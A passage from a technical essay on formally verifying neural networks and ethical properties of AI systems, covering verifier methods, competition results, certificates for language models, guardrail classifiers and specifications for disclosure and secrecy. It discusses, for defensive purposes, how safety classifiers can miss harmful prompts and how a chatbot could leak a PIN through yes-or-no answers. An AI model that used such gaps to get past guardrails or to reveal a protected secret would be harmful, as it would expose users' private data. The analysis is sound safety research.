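Standard mathematics proves that the contraction assumption holds for one program in the paper, a maze solver that repeatedly updates a value for each position. For a Sudoku solver, Slaoui measured a contraction factor of about 0.95 but did not prove it. For a third program, which solves visual puzzles, the assumption holds only if the program has found the right rule. All three programs are conventional algorithms, and Slaoui did not run a trained language model.

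The work does have practical results. On 80 mazes, the stopping rule reduced the average number of cycles from 20 to 11.31, and the program still solved every maze. The mathematics also revealed a mistake in the original rule, which required the first hormone to reach 0.70. Under the equations, that hormone cannot settle above 0.552, and the rule never stopped the system in 4,000 test runs.

One of Slaoui's experiments shows that a settled answer may be wrong. Slaoui froze the Sudoku solver's state for a few steps at random moments. With a stall probability of 10%, the solver got only 7% of the puzzles right if it stopped as soon as its state stopped changing. It got 97% right with the full rule, and also with a simpler rule based on uncertainty.

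Contraction would also be undesirable in a model whose state includes the question, because a contraction has only one resting point, which the system approaches from every starting state. A language model that contracted over all possible texts would eventually give every question the same verdict. The maze solver avoids this because each maze has its own update rule. An ethical reasoner would similarly need a separate rule F_c for each case c, with its own resting point.

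The resting points of similar cases could still lie far apart. Suppose changing the case by one unit changes the result of an update by at most K, and every rule contracts distances by the factor L. The resting points of two cases one unit apart then differ by at most K/(1 − L), which is 10 units when K = 1 and L = 0.9. A proof that each line of reasoning settles therefore does little to guarantee that similar cases get similar verdicts, unless L is well below 1.

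### Scores that stop changing

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Consistency Pipeline*, describe an evaluation in the language of stability. Their program generated 500 prompts about fairness, privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment, gave them to GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek, and scored the answers. The average ethical scores were 0.793 and 0.807 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. This kind of automatic scoring measures real language models and could help developers notice large changes between versions. But the paper defines "ethical equilibrium" as the state in which the change in score from one cycle to the next tends to zero, and does not prove that any model must reach it.

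The definition of equilibrium is also weak, because a score can meet it without ever settling. If the score at cycle t is ½ + ½ sin(ln t), it changes more and more slowly but keeps moving between 0 and 1 forever. A second version of the definition requires only that the score's second derivative be close to zero. A score that falls by 0.01 every cycle has a second derivative of exactly zero, so a steady moral decline would count as equilibrium. This declining model would score 0.99 on the paper's measure of temporal stability, which is 1 minus the average change between cycles.

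Even a score that settles may reflect the test more than the model, because the evaluation program adjusts its prompts and scoring weights as it runs, while the language models' own weights stay fixed. One part of the score, "reasoning coherence", measures the similarity between vector representations of the prompt and the response, so a reply that repeated the prompt would get full marks on that part. Jamshidi and colleagues also report moral consistency above 92%, but they calculate it as 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores, so a model that scored 0.2 on every prompt would achieve 100%.

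### The nearest acceptable behaviour

*A Mathematical Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2026), a preprint about AI systems that do information work, places its guarantees outside the model. It represents a deployed system's behaviour as a probability distribution over the sequences of actions the system might take. The system counts as aligned if this distribution belongs to a set of acceptable distributions defined by limits on risk. The preprint calls these restrictions on behaviour "topological constraints". Its existence theorems concern "aligned projections", which in ordinary mathematical usage would be the acceptable distributions closest to the actual one. The theorems assume regularity under the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

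Such a theorem can be correct without changing how any system behaves. Suppose the acceptable set contains every distribution in which a chatbot leaks private data in at most 1% of conversations, and the actual chatbot leaks it in 5%. An acceptable distribution closest to the chatbot's behaviour may well exist, but the chatbot will keep leaking data at the same rate until somebody finds a way to change its behaviour.

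For systems in use, the preprint proposes rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, such as "never send the file before its owner approves". It also proposes methods for detecting drift and certifying finite logs of behaviour. An advantage of all these is that auditors could apply them without the model's weights. However, the certificates are statistical bounds rather than proofs, and the abstract mentions no trained model that meets the theorems' assumptions. The guarantees also cover only the system's actions, not its reasons for them.

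## What verification tools can prove about neural networks today

A proof about a trained network has to start from its weights. Verifiers do this, but several published stability claims are not based on the weights. The best verifiers can settle most of the field's standard questions within minutes for networks with thousands or millions of parameters. So far, they can prove only narrow properties of language models.

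### Bounding the output

Consider the network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

and suppose somebody wants a proof that y is at most 1.5. The network drops the sign of x, so its true maximum is 1 and the claim is true. A verifier has to derive this from the weights.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, the range-tracking that failed on the privacy network. The verifier works through the network layer by layer:

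1. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
2. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1.
3. y is their sum, so it lies between 0 and 2.

The upper limit of 2 on y is correct but too high to prove the claim, so the verifier returns "unknown". The limit is too high because the method treats the two terms as independent, when both depend on the same x. To reach 2, y would need x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

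This kind of loss grows quickly with network depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran a verifier on handwritten-digit classifiers and replaced tighter bounds with intervals at some intermediate steps. The final bounds changed by less than a millionth for the shallowest network, by up to 5.6 for a deeper one and by up to 792 for the deepest.

Linear relaxation keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these lines, x cancels and the sum is exactly 1, which proves the claim. Some verifiers use a variant based on shapes called zonotopes, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes. This variant replaces each ReLU with a single line and an error range, here x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4.

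The verifier can also choose any slope from 0 to 1 for the lower line, and this choice affects how tight the bound is. For pressures from 0 to 2, the privacy network computes 1 + x − 2·ReLU(x − 1), which has a maximum of 2. The verifier gets an upper bound of 3 if the line below ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of 0 or 1, but it gets the exact maximum if the slope is ½. A method called α-CROWN starts with a slope for every neuron and adjusts them all step by step to tighten the final bound.

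### Splitting the problem

The straight-line bounds still leave gaps around the ReLU. At x = 0 the true value of ReLU(x) is 0, but the upper line gives ½. This gap didn't loosen the bound in the example above, because y is largest at the ends of the range, where the lines touch the ReLU. In a large network, thousands of gaps can add up to a bound too loose to be useful.

Complete verifiers then split the problem into smaller cases, a method called branch-and-bound. In the small network, one split at x = 0 is enough, even with plain intervals. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every permitted x, so the verifier has proved that y is at most 1.5. If it could not settle one half, it would split that half again, and continue until it had proved every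 part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

The amount of computation depends on how many neurons are unstable, meaning that their input is negative for some of the covered inputs and positive for others. Once the verifier fixes the sign of a neuron's input, the ReLU becomes a straight line and its gap disappears, but the verifier then has two problems to solve instead of one. In the small network, one split fixes the signs for both neurons, because x and −x have opposite signs. If each split fixes the sign for only one neuron, the number of parts doubles each time, so thirty unstable neurons can produce about a billion parts. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and if all of them were unstable, there could be 2 × 10^90 parts. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete.

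Verifiers rarely have to examine every part, because good bounds eliminate many of them after a few splits. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, records impossible combinations of neuron states and skips any later part that contains one. α,β-CROWN, which adds branch-and-bound to α-CROWN, bounds thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor (GPU). If a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving each of five ranges gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph gives 2^3072.

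Memory is another limit. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a single layer of 262,144 neurons needed about 4 GB for its weights and about 27 GB in total once the verifier had calculated its bounds. Splitting all of this between two GPUs halved the memory each one needed but loosened the bounds in deeper networks. Splitting only the weights reduced peak memory by 34–39% and left the bounds unchanged. But during branch-and-bound, the adjustable slopes used more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights helps least on the hardest problems.

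### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the yearly contest that supplied the Lyapunov problems above, is the best public record of what verifiers can do. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in the regular track for 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 sets.

The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021, settled 3,164 (94%). It proved that the network met its specification in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it beat tools that research groups had developed for years. NeuralSAT,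 the runner-up in 2025, finished fourth.

The results of one entrant, SuperSimple, show roughly how hard the questions are. It runs a standard search for counterexamples, then tries linear relaxation, and never splits a problem into subproblems. It settled 1,551 questions, only 544 of them with proofs. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs.

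The 94% figure is a success rate on a selected set of problems, not on neural networks in general. A set of problems enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. Proposers also adapt problems to what the tools can handle. For example, one set replaces a tree of small networks with a single larger one, because verifiers had trouble with the step that switches between networks. The time limits, however, tend to lower the figure. Each ACAS Xu question gets 116 seconds, although some of the original proofs took days.

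### Why parameter counts mislead

The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the largest networks don't come with the broadest properties. (safeNLP, the set that deals with sentences, uses networks of about 4,000 parameters.)

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Does the advice follow a given rule over set ranges of the measurements? |
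| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Does the label stay the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255? |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Does the label stay the same if the camera moves or turns very slightly? |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Is the output always above, or always below, a given number? |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Does the label stay the same if one or more pixels change? |

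MetaRoom covers camera movements of only around a hundred-thousandth of a metre, or turns of around a four-thousandth of a degree. A robot's camera shakes more than that whenever the robot moves. Some of the 18 questions about VGG-16 let only a single pixel vary. If one pixel changes a little, most of the network's neurons keep the same sign. The verifier then has few cases to check separately, so a proof about a network with 138 million parameters can be easier than one about a network with 70,000.

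What the tools can prove also depends on the type of network. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler replacement for layer normalization, a standard component. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Most of the weights in the lattice networks are zero.

Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in difficulty. A program called Relusplitter takes a network and produces an equivalent one that is harder to verify, by making stable neurons unstable. To see how this is possible, take a number x between 0 and 1 and replace it with

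½ + ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x).

This always equals x, but it contains two unstable neurons where there were none.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but a verifier may still run out of time. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make robustness provable. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, which used about five weeks of computing time. For one classifier, 14% of the cases timed out.

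That classifier is a wider version of another of the six. Widening it raised accuracy on ordinary images from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images with both a correct classification and a proof of robustness fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. Training for larger changes in the image reduced the timeouts to between 1% and 2%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to about 57%. Developers of a commercial chatbot would be reluctant to accept such a large drop in accuracy.

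### Rounding and wrong answers

The gap between exact arithmetic and computer rounding made it harder for the competition's organizers to decide which answers were right. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changed the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the relaxed one.

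The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the specified range. The organizers run the network on that input with one fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output violates the property with no error allowed, the counterexample counts and refutes any other tool's claim of a proof. If the output violates the property only when the organizers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't refute other tools' claims of a proof.

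Suppose a large network computes the same function as y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property is that y is at least 1.00001 for some x between −1 and 1. In exact arithmetic, no such x exists. A tool that submits x = 1, where y is 1, still keeps its points because it misses by 0.00001, which is within the tolerance. A tool that proved y is always below 1.00001 in this range keeps its points too. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the fixed software also rounds, and borderline answers can still depend on that rounding.

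A proof is safer if it leaves a margin for rounding errors. If a property requires y to be at most 1.5 and a verifier proves that y is at most 1, the property holds on any machine whose rounding errors are shown to stay below 0.5. PyRAT, which finished third, accounts for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor. A company that advertises a proof should be able to state the margin and the largest rounding error.

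Verifiers also have bugs. The organizers counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, 955 from a tool called Agate and none from Vibecheck. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions, so the organizers can usually detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two sets of problems are meant to expose false proofs. One consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks, and the other includes properties whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. One error in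 more than 3,000 answers is an excellent record for software this complex, but someone relying on a single proof can't tell from that record whether the proof is correct.

### Proofs that others can check

A verifier that produced proof files, the certificates described earlier, would remove much of this doubt. Each file would list the splits and the inequalities that prove the property on each part. For the small network, the file would record a split at x = 0 and show that y equals x in one half and −x in the other, and that both are at most 1. A checker would only need to confirm that the parts cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is right. This would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code an AI wrote.

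Proof files grow with the number of splits, so the hardest proofs would also be the longest. The competition doesn't yet require these files, but Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal as research on producing them grows.

Existing proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, are impractical to use directly on neural networks. Daggitt (2026) explains in a set of slides that even small networks have, by his count, tens of millions of parameters, and that writing one down as a formula can crash the proof assistant. PyTorch, which many developers use to build networks, also has more than 3,500 types of operation, each of which would need a formal definition. A practical checker therefore has to be a separate program made for networks.

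### What anyone has proved about language models

The largest language model with a published proof about the whole network appears to be Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on the probability that the model's response to a single fixed prompt is acceptable, as judged by a program. The paper also tests four smaller models.

The method runs the model and tracks the probabilities of its outputs, rather than propagating bounds through the layers. Suppose that after the first run, a complete response that passes has a probability of 0.5, one that fails has 0.3, and unfinished responses that could still go either way have a total of 0.2. The probability of an acceptable response must then lie between 0.5 and 0.7. The program repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished response, which narrows the range, until every unfinished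 response is very unlikely or the budget runs out. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that the limits are valid at every step and that no other order of exploration reaches the same precision in fewer runs.

In one task, models had to continue text chosen to provoke toxic replies, under instructions that encouraged bad behaviour. The program checked whether Llama, sampling tokens at temperature 1 and stopping after at most 32, had at least a 90% probability of giving a response that a toxicity classifier called Detoxify accepts. It proved that Llama met this standard for one of 300 prompts and fell short for 279, and it reached no conclusion for the other 20. In a second task, completing computer code without introducing a security flaw, the program proved that 25 prompts met the 90% standard and 155 fell short, and it reached no conclusion for 120.

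These guarantees apply to a model of commercial size, and verification takes only about two minutes per prompt. But the input set X contains one prompt, so the results don't cover other wordings of the same request. The guarantees also depend on Detoxify to classify responses as toxic, and it can be wrong. Longer and more varied responses take more computation to verify, so the method is poorly suited to long written reasoning. The probabilities come from running the model, so they include that machine's rounding errors, and another server could produce slightly different values.

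Proofs about a range of inputs have reached much smaller transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. One reason is that attention multiplies uncertain quantities together, and straight lines approximate products badly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the products as polynomials instead, and also uses the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. From the ranges alone, the second weight could equal the first. But the weights must add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first is larger by at least 0.2.

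Zhang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. They tried to prove that the most likely next token stays the same when every number in the vectors that represent the input tokens changes by up to 0.002. They succeeded for 20 of 50 texts when they considered the full vocabulary, and for 45 when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens.

A change of 0.002 is at most about 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the only actual text in the covered set is the original, and the certificate doesn't cover even a single typing error. The certificate is also not quite a proof. The method approximates the network by a linear function and has to bound the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues describe their certificates as sound and supply a formula for a guaranteed bound, but for the whole network they used a tighter estimate from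 samples and doubled it for safety. They found no counterexample in 450 combinations of text and distance, on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is good evidence, but the sampled estimate could still be too low somewhere.

*BlockCert* (2025) also depends on a measured premise. It replaces parts of TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, with simplified versions and uses a theorem checked in Lean to bound the total error. But the error of each part is measured on particular prompts, and the paper explicitly does not claim a formal guarantee for all inputs.

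Some guarantees hold for every possible input, but enforcing them can reduce accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) limits the Lipschitz constant throughout training. A 145-million-parameter transformer with a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required raising the bound to 10^264, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful.

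In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs rather than network weights. The programs, such as one that checks whether brackets match, are written in C-RASP, a small language built around counting symbols that captures much of what transformers can learn. Their tool can prove that two such programs accept exactly the same texts, however long. The proof applies to the programs, though, and existing translations from transformers into C-RASP work only for idealized models.

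A developer could still prove that a large model's verdicts are stable across a fixed list of prompts. Suppose the developer writes 1,000 wordings of one dilemma and instructs the model to answer with a single token. One run per wording gives the probability of every possible answer, so 1,000 runs show whether "permissible" always gets at least 90%. If X consists of exactly those wordings, the result is a proof for the machine that ran them, because the runs cover all of X. It is also an ordinary test, and it establishes nothing about wordings outside the list.

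## Turning an ethical requirement into a formal specification

To prove that a model meets a requirement on wordings nobody has listed, a developer has to describe both the whole set of input texts and the condition on the output in terms a verifier can use. The engineers behind ACAS Xu could write both as ranges of numbers. A requirement such as "never help with anything harmful" contains no numbers, and it doesn't specify which prompts ask for harmful help or which replies give it. Requirements to be "honest" or "fair" are no easier to formalize.

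### Why images are easier than sentences

For images, a specification can rely mostly on distance. If someone changes every colour value in a photograph of a stop sign by at most 1/255, the result looks the same to a person and should get the same label. Text has no change that small, because the smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a character. A short edit can also reverse the right verdict, as adding the word "not" did in the example of the surgeon.

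One response is to measure distance between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for a text, and developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Embeddings lie in a continuous space, but almost none of the points in that space correspond to a sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap and measure its effect on proofs.

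They used two collections of English sentences. One contains questions about whether the speaker is a robot, along with similar sentences that are not such questions. The other contains medical questions and unrelated ones. For each collection, they trained a small classifier and drew a region around the embedding of every sentence it should catch. They then counted how many regions the tool ERAN could verify and how many automatically reworded sentences fell inside at least one region.

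| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 in each direction | 89% | 2% | 98% | 0.1% |
| Cube, 0.05 in each direction | 0% | 38% | 5% | 28% |
| Box around variants of the sentence | 2% | 48% | 50% | 29% |

Most of the proofs succeed for the smallest cubes, but only 10 of the 11,209 reworded medical questions lie inside any of these cubes. The larger cubes contain far more sentences, but ERAN could complete few of the proofs for them.

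### Boxes built from rewordings

The last row of the table comes from letting the sentences determine the shape of the region. The same approach produced *safeNLP*, the set of problems about sentences in the yearly verification contest. For a question such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", it works as follows:

1. Programs generate variants of the question. Some have typing errors or a different word order, and others are full rephrasings by a chatbot called Vicuna.
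2. An embedding model turns each variant into 384 numbers, and a standard statistical method reduces these to 30.
3. For each of the 30 numbers, the smallest and largest values among the variants set the sides of a box.
4. A verifier tries to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box as a question about being a robot.

The classifier has 4,226 parameters. It passes the 30 numbers through 128 neurons and returns two scores. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark contains 1,080 such problems, each with a time limit of 20 seconds.

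Drawing boxes this way makes proofs easier. The medical boxes in the table have about 200 times the volume of the larger cubes, yet ERAN proved ten times as many of them. When Casadio and colleagues also trained the classifiers on the boxes and switched to a more precise verifier, the share of boxes proved rose to 45% for robot questions and 82% for medical ones. Training on boxes also helped in ordinary tests. In one comparison, the share of reworded robot questions that the classifier caught rose from 72% to 95%, though false alarms also increased.

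A proof about a box in embedding space guarantees that the classifier will catch any text whose embedding falls inside it, but nobody can tell from the box which texts those are. Checking whether the guarantee covers a new question requires computing the question's embedding, and running the classifier on that embedding takes almost no extra work. The proof is therefore mainly useful for showing in advance that the classifier will catch a family of rewordings.

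That assurance depends on how well the boxes cover the questions people actually ask. The 48% in the table includes rewordings in boxes that the verifier failed to prove, so the proofs cover fewer than 48% of the rewordings. The test rewordings also came from the same kinds of programs that generated the boxes. Someone who types "Should I be picturing a face?" wants to know whether they are talking to a person, but the embedding of that sentence could lie well outside every box.

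The proof also doesn't cover the embedding model, which does most of the interpretation of the sentence and has 22 million parameters, over 5,000 times as many as the classifier. If the embedding model places a sentence with a different meaning inside a box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will give that sentence the wrong label.

Bad rewordings cause the same problem. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. Two reviewers each checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the robot collection, and judged that 20% and 24% of them no longer fit the original label. If a box includes such a sentence, the specification requires the model to give it the wrong label, and a proof that the model meets the specification shows that it mislabels the sentence.

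How much this matters depends on the classifier's job. A chatbot that needlessly mentions that it is an AI does little harm. But if the classifier decides which prompts are safe to answer, and is proved to label everything in a box safe, then any dangerous prompt in that box is guaranteed to get through. Casadio and colleagues therefore prove boxes only for the kind of sentence that the classifier must catch.

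### Harm as a region of activations

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) define harm by examples, because harmful messages vary too much in meaning for anyone to generate them all by rewording a single sentence. They trained three guardrail classifiers, which screen the messages going into and out of a chatbot and block harmful ones. The classifiers were based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic exchanges from a public dataset through each classifier. For each one, they recorded the activations just before the final layer and drew a box around the 10,000 points. Their specification requires the classifier to flag every point in the box.

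This makes verification very cheap, because it involves only the final layer. That layer multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A higher sum always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in the box lies at a corner. To find that corner, one takes the lower end of each activation's range if its weight is positive and the upper end if its weight is negative. The lowest sum is

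z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢ·lᵢ, wᵢ·uᵢ),

where b is the bias and activation i has weight wᵢ and ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, but the formula needs only 30 comparisons.

Suppose there are two activations with weights 2 and −1, the bias is 0, and the box runs from 1 to 2 for the first activation and from 0 to 3 for the second. The lowest weighted sum is 2·1 − 1·3 = −1, which gives a score of about 0.27. If the classifier flags messages that score above 0.5, it fails the specification.

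The failure may not correspond to any real message. Suppose the box came from three toxic messages with activations (1, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 3). Their sums are 2, 1.5 and 1, so the classifier flags all three. The failure occurs at (1, 3), away from all three, and perhaps no sentence anyone could write has those activations. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to line up with the data, as Casadio and colleagues also did. The three messages lie on a straight line, so the rotated box shrinks to the segment between the first and the last. The sum never falls below 1 on that segment, so the proof succeeds.

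Kezins and colleagues tried single boxes and sets of smaller ones, but the proof failed for all three real classifiers because every configuration contained a counterexample. Some of the 10,000 toxic examples themselves score far below the threshold, so empty corners in the boxes don't fully explain the failures.

| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic examples | Toxic test examples caught | Probabilistic coverage |
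|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86 of 100 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85 of 100 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100 of 100 | 80% |

The single boxes were therefore bound to fail, because each contains all 10,000 examples and one example below the threshold violates the specification. Kezins and colleagues also ran the classifiers on the examples, which reveals the violation without any formal method. It also identifies the messages that get through, whereas nobody can turn a corner of the box back into text.

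The last column of the table comes from a weaker specification. Kezins and colleagues fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic activations and calculated what share of each fitted distribution the classifier would flag. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but the activations from real toxic messages may be distributed differently. The calculated share for Llama was 80%, yet its classifier caught all 100 toxic test examples. If the classifier missed a fifth of toxic messages, its chance of catching all 100 in a random sample would be about two in ten billion. The 80% figure therefore probably reflects a poor fit.

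Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raised its coverage to a reported 100%. This figure must be rounded, because a bell curve never reaches zero, and one of the known toxic examples scores only 0.07. The lower threshold also made the classifier block many more harmless messages, so its accuracy on the test examples fell from 90% to 70.5%.

Even a successful proof would have covered little for Llama. A single box that Kezins and colleagues built from 9,900 toxic examples contained only 23 of 100 others. Using several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28. For GPT-2, a single box contained 83 of the 100, but also many harmless messages. The proof would also not cover the layers that turn a message into activations, which contain nearly all of Llama's 8 billion parameters. Kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as encouraging self-harm, would have no box.

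### Whose ethics to specify

People largely agree on which messages are toxic, at least in clear cases, but much less on moral dilemmas. In *Exploring Verification Frameworks for Social Choice Alignment*, Ciupa, Belle and Komendantskaya (2025) draw on social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They consider neural networks that learn people's moral preferences in dilemmas a self-driving car or a rescue robot might face, and propose using robustness properties to check whether the groups of preferences a network learns are stable. Their initial results suggest that the models are vulnerable to small changes in morally critical scenarios, and they recommend combining verification with further training.

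This position paper doesn't offer a finished proof, but its aim is sensible. A network that represents people's moral preferences shouldn't change its answer because of an irrelevant detail. Proving this would still leave open whose preferences the network should learn and how to combine them. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) notes that the preferences varied substantially across cultures.

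The method of combining people's preferences can reverse the result. Suppose 900 people in one country and 100 in another are asked whether a car should swerve in a certain situation, and 60% of the first group and 10% of the second say yes. If every person counts equally, 55% are in favour. If every country counts equally, 35% are. A verifier could use either result as its specification, and a proof that the system meets it would be equally valid.

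*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the more basic objection that people's preferences are facts about people, and questions whether any way of adding them up can establish what is right. A company can reasonably take the political position that a machine used by the public should follow the public's views whether or not they are correct, but it should then describe its guarantee as agreement with a particular survey.

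A developer who starts from moral theory instead of surveys still has to combine competing moral values, which *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik) distinguishes from combining different people's views. Rival theories can require opposite verdicts on the same case, as the trolley problems showed. Giving each theory a weight would produce a single verdict, but someone has to choose the weights.

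Researchers who test language models face the same difficulty. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers on the ethical competence of these models, found that most studies compare the models' answers with a "ground truth", despite philosophical arguments for moral pluralism. A proof that relies on disputed answers would be as open to dispute as a test score that relies on them, though it might seem more conclusive.

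### Checking a theory and checking its verdicts

Dennis and Fisher accept that it may be impossible to formalize "always does the right thing", but they identify two kinds of property that developers can formalize. One is that a system correctly implements its chosen ethical theory. The other is that the rules, as written, give the right verdict in specific scenarios where the developers have identified the right course of action.

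In one example, a smart home can turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Its reasoning program follows the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers assigned a value of −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity, and a value of 10 to people being safe. In a fire at night, the program ruled out the evacuation. People needed the lights to see their way out, so having the lights on was a means to their safety, and its negative value made it a forbidden means.

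The program had applied the principle correctly, so it would pass a check of the first kind, but it fails the requirement that the home should evacuate people whenever there is a fire, day or night. Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a list of values, because many of them would not foresee this result. The developers could not agree on a satisfactory fix.

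Dennis and Fisher have verified properties of both kinds for hand-written reasoning programs. For example, they checked that a robot following Isaac Asimov's three laws would break the third, which tells it to protect itself, only if every other available plan broke one of the first two. A trained network usually contains no written theory to check its implementation against. Scenario checks are easier to apply to a network, since "if there is a fire, tell people to leave" describes both the inputs and the required output. For a language model, though, that scenario covers every message that describes a fire, so the developer again needs a way to define a set of texts.

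### Narrow duties

Supporters of formal methods can reply that developers don't have to settle ethics before they specify anything. Few people would dispute that a chatbot should admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks, and Ladner and colleagues note that recent EU legislation requires this. A rule against revealing a particular record is also fairly uncontroversial. This is a good reply, though it works better for the rule about the record than for the rule about admitting to being an AI.

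Even the duty to disclose requires some judgement. In the robot collection, 680 of the 6,800 sentences are ambiguous about whether the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI. Casadio and colleagues grouped them with the clear questions as a precaution. That is reasonable, but other cases are harder. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a sea captain in a story and later asks the captain, "Are you human?" The duty as stated doesn't settle whether the chatbot should stay in character.

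The condition on the reply is also difficult to write. If it requires only that the reply contain the words "I am an AI", the chatbot could satisfy it and still claim to be human later in the same reply. Something similar happened when Casadio and colleagues told Vicuna to answer medical questions only by stating that it was not authorized to give medical advice. Some replies included the statement and then gave advice.

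A broader duty to begin every reply with a notice that the user is talking to an AI would be easier to specify. X would contain every conversation, and P would compare the first few words of the reply with a fixed text. No classifier would have to recognize the question, and an ordinary program could add the notice, so nobody would have to prove anything about the network. The rest of the reply could still contradict the notice, but the user would at least have seen it.

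A similar problem arises in specifying the duty to protect a record. Suppose a chatbot's instructions contain a customer's four-digit PIN. The obvious specification, that no reply may contain those four digits in order, is precise but still allows the chatbot to spell out the digits in words or answer questions such as "Is it above 5,000?" Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of the 10,000 possible PINs.

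Computer security offers a better specification, called noninterference. Let p(y | x, s) be the probability that the chatbot gives the reply y to the conversation x when its instructions contain the secret s. The requirement is

p(y | x, s) = p(y | x, s′) for every x and y and for all secrets s and s′.

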